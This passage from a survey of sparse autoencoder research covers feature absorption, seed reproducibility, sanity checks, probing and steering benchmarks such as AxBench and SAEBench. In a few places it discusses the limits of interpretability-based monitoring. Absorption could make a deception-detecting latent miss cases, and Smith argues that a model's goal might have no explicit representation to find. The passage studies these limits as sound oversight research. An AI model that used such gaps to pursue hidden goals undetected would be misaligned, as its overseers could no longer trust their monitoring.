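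By 2025 the approach had spread beyond text. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies it to models trained on data from individual cells. Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of the same year is the best-known descendant of the approach. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces many behaviours with cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of several later ones. It also keeps the error nodes from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, as agarriga notes.

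The resulting graphs are enormous. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues liked the work as a source of hypotheses, and gave much of the credit to its methods for pruning the graphs and its tools for reading what is left. The commenter also praised the researchers for accepting that people may have to regroup latents by hand, since they no longer believed that a dictionary uncovers the "true basis" in which a model computes.

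## Do the learned features belong to the model?

Many people who trained sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024 hoped to find this "true basis", the list of concepts that the model itself computes with. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes an early Anthropic ambition to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". With a complete list, a researcher might check a safety property, such as that the model will never lie. For this, the latents would have to be readable and also be the model's own units, with none missing.

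Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic. Units are unique if there is only one correct list of them, and atomic if they do not break down into smaller meaningful parts.

Lewis Smith's August 2024 essay, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, had already distinguished two claims behind the hope. The weak claim is that models represent some concepts as directions, and Smith thought the evidence for it was good. The strong claim is that all of a model's computation operates on such directions, and that each one stands for something a person can understand. Only the strong claim implies that a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the model completely. Smith doubted that many researchers would defend the strong claim explicitly, but he thought their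 plans often depended on it.

### Board games with known answers

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so some researchers turned to a model where some of the concepts were known. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Earlier work had shown that linear probes on its activations can tell whether each square is empty, holds a piece of the player about to move, or holds an opponent's piece.

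A LessWrong post from March 2024 describes an attempt to find the same information without labels. The experiment used a newly trained copy of OthelloGPT and a probe for each of the 64 squares, with three properties to detect per square, or 192 in total. The score was the chance that a detector ranks a random position with the property above a random position without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored above 0.9 on 180 properties, all except the 12 for the four central squares.

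The author then trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the 512-dimensional residual stream at layer 6. Only 9 of the 180 properties had a latent that scored above 0.9, and all nine were about whether a square was empty. Emptiness is easier to determine than ownership, because a square stays filled once anyone has played there, while its owner changes whenever its piece flips.

The count depended on the set-up, and rose to 33 after readers suggested using earlier layers and separate weights for the encoder and decoder. One commenter also suspected that the autoencoder had seen far too little data. The new copy of OthelloGPT was also much worse than the original at predicting legal moves, with an error rate of 5% against 0.01%. But a group of MATS trainees working with Nanda had trained autoencoders on the original model and got similar results.

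A result of 33 out of 180 is less clearly a failure. One latent fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white pieces, and more weakly when E2 to E6 did. The sparsity penalty is smaller for one latent that covers a run of five pieces than for five latents that each cover a single square. A commenter objected that researchers cannot choose which concepts a model uses. The author replied that this was the worrying part, because the autoencoder could return other readable latents and miss a description in the model that people understand.

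Adam Karvonen, Benjamin Wright and co-authors built a benchmark using models trained on chess and Othello, games in which a program can list the exact state of the board. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the benchmark's autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. This is some of the better evidence that latents can reflect what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues caution that language is different because concepts in text tend to be rare, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be.

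*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) also favours autoencoders over linear probes on OthelloGPT. It reports that the autoencoders gave a more robust picture of features built from several parts, while the probes mainly detected whatever helped with classification.

### A general latent that falls silent

Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept among several latents, does little harm if researchers can find all the pieces. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), written in the LASR Labs research programme, gives an example from Gemma Scope, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a capital L and another on tokens that start with a lowercase l. The paper's main subject is a worse fault that Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption, in which a latent that seems to track a general concept fails to fire in some cases because a more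 specific latent fires instead.

"A is for Absorption" studied first letters because the correct answer is always known. It gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", recorded the residual stream at the word ("tartan" here), and trained a linear probe for each letter. It then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe.

In one layer 3 dictionary, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 fires on words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it fires on, is 0.81 out of 1. Latent 6510 does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, latent 1085 fires, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants.

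Chanin and colleagues checked whether latent 1085 was supplying the missing information. Its direction has a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But its value is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" damaged the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the S component from its direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

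A small calculation shows why training leads to this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation is x = s + h. Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct it perfectly:

Separate: directions s and h, values (1, 1), L1 penalty 2α

Absorbing: directions s and (s + h)/√2, values (0, √2), L1 penalty 1.41α

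With α = 0.2, the loss on "short" is 0.4 for the separate dictionary and 0.28 for the absorbing one. On every other S-word, both dictionaries use the s latent at 1 and have the same loss. Absorption never raises the loss because "short" always starts with S. The encoder can also implement it. If the general latent has the encoder direction s − h, it activates at 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short".

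An experiment on artificial data supports this. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four known features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of the two features' directions.

Absorption is one of the most damaging findings about the method, because the sparsity penalty causes it and more data will not remove it. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They probably undercounted, since their measure counts a case only when all the latents for a letter are inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. Dashboards hide the problem because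 they show the text on which a latent fires, not the text on which it should have fired. Anyone using a latent to watch for deception would risk missing cases for the same reason.

However, first letters form an unusually tidy hierarchy, and the study did not measure absorption for abstract concepts. Matryoshka training reduces absorption. The dictionary also still contains the information about "short", although a researcher may need many more latents than expected to collect all of it.

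### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They compared them with a procedure they call stitching, in which they add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the reconstruction now counts it twice.

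Testing every combination would have taken too much computing, so the researchers used similarity as a shortcut. On GPT-2, they counted a latent as new if its direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the 768 in the smallest.

One of the 657 fires on the phrase "make sure". On text where it is active, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's errors are 2.52 and 2.23, respectively. The smallest dictionary therefore does worst where the larger one has an extra latent, which suggests that it lacked the concept rather than representing it imprecisely. The error was also still falling at the largest sizes tested, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. Completeness may require a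 much larger dictionary, but larger dictionaries have a different problem.

Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give each combination its own latent and describe the blue square with only one. The sparsity penalty, which also causes absorption, favours the larger dictionary, although its latents add no information and hide what a blue square has in common with a blue circle.

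To test whether real latents are combinations of this kind, the team trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. This "meta-autoencoder" has 2,304 latents and uses about four of them to rebuild each direction. Here is how it broke down three of the original latents, in the team's summary of machine-written descriptions:

| Original latent | Its parts |
|---|---|
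| Albert Einstein | scientific topics; fame; astronomy; German; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | sport; an initial R; Ireland; leagues |
| Android operating system | phones; operating systems; cities in California |

GPT-4o-mini then used the descriptions of a latent's parts to guess which of five descriptions belonged to the latent itself. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary small dictionaries. These results make it hard to regard the large dictionary's latents as basic.

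The parts need not be basic either. The meta-autoencoder accounts for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and it has its own sparsity target, so there is no more reason to think its units belong to the model. The model might still use a direction for Einstein as a single unit, even if that direction lies close to the ones for science and fame. Leask and colleagues do not claim to have found the right units, and they are unsure whether any exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. Their evidence comes from two small models and does not include very large dictionaries like Anthropic's.

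### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a dictionary lists a model's own concepts, two training runs on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose, of EleutherAI, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then gave each latent in one dictionary its own partner in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions, and called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

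Paulo and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. With 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Shared latents had better automated scores on average, but many unshared ones were readable too. One had the description "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner had a similarity of 0.10 and an unrelated description. Each run therefore misses readable concepts that another run would find. Logan Riggs's 2023 working rule, that agreement between dictionaries is the sign of a real feature, would have excluded these latents.

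The overlap rose with longer training and fell with more latents. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had reported that over 90% of latents were shared. TopK reconstructed better, but its latents were less reproducible, which the usual graph of accuracy against L0 does not show. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may partly explain similar latents in neighbouring layers of that suite.

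The latents could be real despite low overlap, since each run might learn a different selection from a larger set of real concepts. But low overlap does mean that no single dictionary can be treated as the complete list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose the activations, but not the only one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders can work well even if their features aren't reproducible.

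### Random models and random dictionaries

A latent can be readable and turn up in every run, yet still reflect the text more than the model. Heap and colleagues tested this in a paper first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word gave the model a different input each time.

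They trained TopK autoencoders on every version and sampled 100 latents from each. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent and then judged whether marked words in new text fitted the description. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models.

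Random weights can preserve structure that is already in the text. If the input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and the columns of D are their directions, then a layer that multiplies by a random matrix W outputs Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are active along new directions, so an autoencoder can still separate them. Real layers do more than multiply, but Heap and colleagues saw a similar effect in small random networks with a ReLU. They left open whether random networks mostly preserve this structure or add to it.

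Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and here the trained and random models differed. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models most latents stayed tied to one token or a few. The experiment therefore shows that a good automated score does not prove a model has learned concepts, but Heap and colleagues say explicitly that it does not rule out autoencoders finding more in trained models than in random ones.

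Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model but made parts of the autoencoder random. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations of 100 numbers each, built from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 at a similarity above 0.8, although its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variation.

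In a more realistic version, some directions were far rarer than others. All four methods tested explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the features were packed much more densely than in dictionaries trained on language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

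The team then trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. One kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values throughout training, and another did the same with the encoder directions. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder directions could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values.

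The soft-frozen version came close to the fully trained one, with an automated score of 0.88 against 0.90 and 79% of the variation explained against 85%. It matched or beat the fully trained version in a causal editing test, where researchers swap latent values to change one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving its other facts alone.

However, that version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So a latent could obey the restriction and still point substantially towards a real concept.

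The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did worse on most measures. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variation and scored about 0.6 on causal editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an automated score above 0.7. But on sparse probing with a single latent, random decoder directions tied with full training at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance, and the test uses only the best one.

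Learned directions therefore matter, but less than the usual scores suggested. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They propose that anyone introducing a new kind of autoencoder first show that it clearly beats the frozen versions.

### Features that form curves

All of these tests treat a concept as a single direction. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the early hope that each direction would be one concept and that distance along it would correspond to something like intensity or confidence. Some concepts have a different shape. Joshua Engels and co-authors found a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose combined reconstructions place the days of the week in a circle.

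Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. An autoencoder can represent them exactly with seven latents, one per day. Each latent's dashboard shows a single day and looks like a success. But the order of the days appears only in the angles between the latents' directions, and a model could use that order to compute which day comes three days after Friday.

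Four latents pointing right, up, left and down would also reproduce every day exactly, with at most two active at a time, but none would correspond to a particular day. Rotating all four by the same angle gives another, equally exact dictionary. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this kind of freedom may be one reason different seeds give different latents.

The circle is also a limited success for the method, since researchers found it by examining a group of latents together. A defender of the strong hypothesis can widen the definition of a feature from a line to a plane or a curve. In the comments under his essay, Smith called this a common move and complained that people had often left the hypothesis vague, which made it hard to disprove.

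### Smith's argument against the strong hypothesis

Smith's main objection would hold even if autoencoders recovered every direction perfectly. He borrows it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations, such as a number in a spreadsheet cell, from tacit ones, which exist only in how a whole system behaves.

Suppose a chess program searches 200 moves ahead and rates move A above move B. In some sense it knows that A is better, but the reason may not be stored anywhere inside it. Even if we found a picture of the board in a player's head, we would still have to explain how the player uses it to choose a move. At some point the explanation has to describe the mechanism that makes the choice. Similarly, a latent for Arabic shows that a model recognises Arabic but not how.

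Smith also questions whether every direction should be readable. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so a dashboard of example texts would make it look like noise. Even ordinary concepts lack clear boundaries, since "dog" could be one simple concept or a bundle of breeds.

These points matter most for the plan to make a model safe by cataloguing its features. A bacterium behaves as though it were trying to spread its genes, without representing that aim anywhere. If a model could pursue a goal in the same way, searching its latents for that goal would find nothing, however complete the dictionary. Smith's argument does not show that language models work like this, and he accepted that they represent many interesting things explicitly. He thought searching for explicit representations could still be a good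 way to find examples of worrying behaviour, but not to guarantee that there was none.

One commenter pointed out that current techniques could not distinguish a model without such features from one whose features people cannot understand. Smith replied that a clear counterexample would be a mechanism that serves a purpose in the model and does not break down into directions. He admitted that the linear part of the hypothesis was difficult to test by itself.

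In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and should have titled it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He thought the hypothesis had been extremely widespread among interpretability researchers when he wrote the essay, but much less so by the time of the review. He said people still found sparse autoencoders valuable for exploring and debugging models, but left open whether they were worth what they cost to develop.

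## Tests against simpler methods

It is hard to settle whether a sparse autoencoder's latents match a model's own concepts, but easier to test whether they are useful. A researcher can give a sparse autoencoder and an ordinary method the same data and compare their results on a downstream task, meaning one that can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability. Few people had done this by the spring of 2024, and one critic publicly complained about the lack of such tests.

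### Casper's complaint

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, who had written a long series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, each with a probability. The paper was *Scaling Monosemanticity*. On the day it came out, he graded it in *EIS XIII* (2024) and judged that it had fulfilled three of the predictions. He gained 1 − p points for each of those three and lost p points for each of the other seven, where p was the probability he had given. His total was −0.74, because his probabilities added up to 3.74 and three predictions were fulfilled.

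Casper objected that Anthropic had shown hand-picked examples but had not shown that sparse autoencoders could compete with other ways of diagnosing or repairing a model. He had begun to wonder about "safety washing", meaning research that makes a company look careful without making its models safer. But he did not think all of the work was misguided, and he praised *Sparse Feature Circuits* for trying a useful task that was not cherry-picked.

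One reader answered that it was important to learn whether the technique worked on large models, and that independent researchers could run the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. That division of labour is reasonable, but the method's usefulness remains unproven until somebody runs the comparisons. Another reader asked why steering did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that a proper test would fix a list of edits in advance, check whether the autoencoder could make them, and compare the results with fine-tuning and existing steering methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be awkward, since an autoencoder needs so much computing before the first edit.

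A third reader, who largely agreed with him, had looked through the examples for Anthropic's latent for AI risk. Some of the text that activated it most weakly was clearly about AI risk. Anyone using the latent to detect such text would therefore have to flag every activation, however small, and might still miss cases.

One prediction Casper marked as unfulfilled was that Anthropic would find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as rival methods could. Later in 2024, two MATS trainees and their co-author tried something similar in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024). They looked for latents tied to dangerous biology and forced them to negative values whenever they fired. This worked less well than existing unlearning methods.

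### A hopeful result on probing

Probing looked like a more promising task. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one concept, and people who monitor models already use probes. Neel Nanda proposed the project to two of his MATS trainees, who carried it out in a two-week sprint. In November 2024 Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels posted the results under the title *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*

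They did not expect an advantage when labelled data was plentiful, because an autoencoder discards part of the activation and a probe on the full activation should do at least as well. With only a few examples, a probe on thousands of raw numbers can fit chance patterns in the data. If a handful of meaningful latents contains the answer, a probe restricted to those latents is less likely to do so. The same argument applies when some labels are false.

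The pair collected more than 60 yes-or-no classification datasets, on subjects such as spam, sentiment and the nationality of historical figures. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, took the activations at layer 20, and trained a probe on the 100 latents that differed most between the two classes. Over all datasets and training sizes, this probe beat the best of five ordinary methods 27% of the time. With fewer than 34 training examples, it did so 35% of the time. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, it won on more than 40% of datasets. They found no advantage when the test data came from a different source than the training data, or when one class was much rarer than the other.

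They concluded that these probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. However, a win rate of 27% is a weaker result than it sounds. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on each of three tasks and the autoencoder probe scores 0.93, 0.85 and 0.80. Using the autoencoder probe on all three tasks gives a worse average, and using it only where it wins requires knowing beforehand which task that will be. The post's results hinted at this problem, since the autoencoder probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses at small training sizes.

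### How stronger baselines erased the gains

The same pair led the full paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, February 2025), which expanded the collection to 113 datasets. Some of the tasks were deliberately hard, such as deciding whether a headline had run on the front page. The team used Google's free Gemma Scope dictionaries and repeated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B.

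In their scoring method, the "quiver of arrows", the researchers chose a method using only what a practitioner would know. They tried every available method, kept the one that did best on validation data, and scored it on separate test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods (logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network) and once with autoencoder probes added. The difference between the two test scores is what the autoencoder contributes. All scores were AUC, the measure from the OthelloGPT experiment, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

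With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, validation picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team then tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What the team varied | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no meaningful gain at any ratio |
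| Label noise | up to half the training labels flipped | no meaningful gain at any level |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets translated, reworded or moved to new subjects | often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data would have misled a practitioner, so the team compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The label-noise result reverses the most encouraging finding in the post. The paper's probe used a dictionary of 16,000 latents, while the post's used a million. This difference may explain some of the change, but probably not much, because dictionary size hardly affected the scores in standard conditions.

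In one of the failures on shifted data, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. The team had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. A reader of its dashboard would have thought it represented the concept of a living room, but it was closer to a detector for two English words. The team also asked a language model to discard latents that looked irrelevant. This raised the score by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the change of data had lowered it.

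Autoencoder probes seemed more competitive when they read several tokens at once. Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that classifiers built on latents slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni's probes read only the final token. Kantamneni's autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets with that method. When Kantamneni's team copied Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the figure rose to 19.6%.

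The ordinary probe in Anthropic's comparison had also taken maximums, one for each coordinate of the activation. This is a poor way to summarise raw activations, because a single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own. The team replaced it with a probe that learns where to look:

score = a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + … + aₙ(xₙ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and v is the direction the probe detects. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the activation points along a second learned direction, q. A text can therefore get nearly all its score from one telling word. Adding this probe to the baselines lowered the autoencoder's win rate from 19.6% to 8.7%.

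The cases that had most excited the pair in November involved faulty datasets. One dataset was for classifying texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A single latent scored about 0.8 on it by firing mainly on punctuation, because the machine-written texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Later the team ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation, so the autoencoder had been convenient for this discovery but not necessary.

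The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or not, and more than a thousand papers have cited it. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and where it disagreed with the label, the label often looked wrong. For example, "Our love their." was labelled grammatical. The team had three language models label 1,000 sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's for 25% of them. Logistic regression also flagged many of the wrong labels. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single latent was still clearly the most accurate method. But its accuracy over all the sentences was about the same as the other methods', so it must have been less accurate than they were on the correctly labelled ones.

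The paper also tested whether autoencoders had improved over time. Probing scores rose slightly across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of work on improving accuracy at a given L0 had produced no clear gain on this task.

The study has limits that favour the baselines. The team used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and a concept that one latent captures at another layer might be spread out at this one. Every task also names its concept in advance and supplies labels, so the study does not test autoencoders on what they are best suited for, finding things nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues say that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help only a little with probing, and they offer their work as one carefully tested data point. The autoencoder was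 still more convenient, because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its latents, and a probe on several latents shows several separate reasons for a decision.

Other classification results have been more favourable. A survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues compares this study with one that found an advantage for autoencoders, but only against probes on the last token. Both studies tried combining tokens, so that alone can't explain why they disagree, and the survey concludes that the choice of baseline matters. At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues also got a negative result when they used autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts.

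### Steering and the AxBench scores

Golden Gate Claude had made steering famous. In January 2025 a group mostly at Stanford published *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of sparse autoencoders with other ways of controlling a model. It took the 500 concepts for each test from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. This should have suited the autoencoders, since every concept was supposed to have its own latent.

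For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the model under test supplied 72 ordinary ones. These became the training data for the methods that need labels. The simplest of them is difference-in-means:

w = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

The researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations while it answers an instruction. They detect the concept in a new text by measuring how far the text's activations point along w. The autoencoder method doesn't use the training data, because the autoencoder's latent already has a direction and a description.

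For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that repeats the concept endlessly and ignores the instruction scores 0. In prompting, the obvious alternative, a language model writes an instruction for the tested model to include the concept in its answer.

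| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the group's own trained direction | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder latent, picked by description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder latent, picked using the labels | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
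| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Each number is an average over two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. The detection column shows that most of the autoencoder's deficit came from its descriptions. Its score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used the labelled data to pick the latent. Using labels gives up the autoencoder's main advantage, that it doesn't need them, and the result is about as good as a classifier that uses only word counts.

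Using labels to pick latents did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues note that a latent that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it. Similarly, the supervised probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the autoencoder. Difference-in-means steered better than the autoencoder but still poorly, scoring 0.239 out of 2. Only the fine-tuned models and ReFT-r1 came anywhere near prompting. Wu and colleagues also warned that automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss abstract concepts, which may have made the autoencoders look worse than they are.

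### Replies to AxBench

In May 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to the model's input, while others mainly affect its output. One latent at layer 8 of Gemma fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it a little did nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model write "school school school". Amplifying a latent for hair at layer 22 produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

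Researchers can sort latents with little compute by giving each one an output score. They first multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns activations into word predictions, which gives the 20 tokens the latent should promote. Then they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent turned up, and measure how much the probability of one of those tokens increases. That increase, adjusted for the token's rank, is the output score. In early layers nearly all latents scored near zero, and high scores appeared only in the last third of the model.

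| Steering score on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement that makes autoencoders competitive with supervised methods. The gain is real, but the filter accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement also appeared in the rerun without a filter. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun used different instructions or that the language model's ratings were unstable, and either possibility is a reason to distrust small differences on this benchmark. The filter also drops the concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for the rival methods cover all the concepts.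 The higher average doesn't help a user who needs one of the dropped concepts. Prompting remained about twice as good as the autoencoders.

Later work has kept improving the selection of latents. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders on three models and tested whether those with better automated interpretability scores also steered better. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the interpretability and steering scores ranked a pair of autoencoders in the same order about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. The team then chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. These latents steered 52.5% better than those chosen by output score. Among them, the link between readability and steering disappeared, although people had valued latents for steering because they were readable.

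*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives another reason why it is hard to select latents for steering. Ranking latents by how well they correlate with the wanted behaviour and keeping the top few does not find the best ones. Feature splitting spreads a concept over several latents, and lower-ranked latents that point in nearly the same direction as a trained probe can steer about as well as the top few.

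In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark focused on the latents' descriptions instead. In *Steering LLMs?*, they matched latents to the tags that people put on their questions at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A latent that fires often on posts tagged "baseball" and rarely on others gets the label "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums, the latents then scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench.

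That comparison somewhat favors the latents, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's harder descriptions. Prompting also improved on the simple tags and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and do not recommend it for products. They see its value in research, because a latent that makes the model write about baseball has passed a stricter test of its label than one that only fires on baseball text.

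Plain directions sometimes beat prompting. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language while staying on the subject, and combines the two scores with a harmonic mean. Difference-in-means on ordinary activations beat every other method, including prompting, in most languages. Prompting failed completely in some languages. Language may suit difference-in-means because it is a property of the whole text.

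The autoencoder did much worse in the same comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difference-in-means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on an autoencoder's latents. They caution against blaming the latents for the whole gap. The plain method did best at layer 20 and the autoencoder at layer 25, and the layers tested also differed between the two methods. Still, the plain pipeline performed better and took fewer resources to build.

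### A benchmark for autoencoders

Most newcomers were not comparing autoencoders with other methods. They were comparing one autoencoder with another, usually by reconstruction accuracy at a given L0. *SAEBench*, published in March 2025, was an attempt to give them better measures. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the project in MATS, and it has 15 authors, among them Joseph Bloom, Callum McDougall, Samuel Marks and Nanda. Neuronpedia hosts the results. The benchmark scores each autoencoder in eight ways:

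| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered at a given L0 | how well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | whether a written description predicts where a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | whether one latent, or a few, can classify a known concept |
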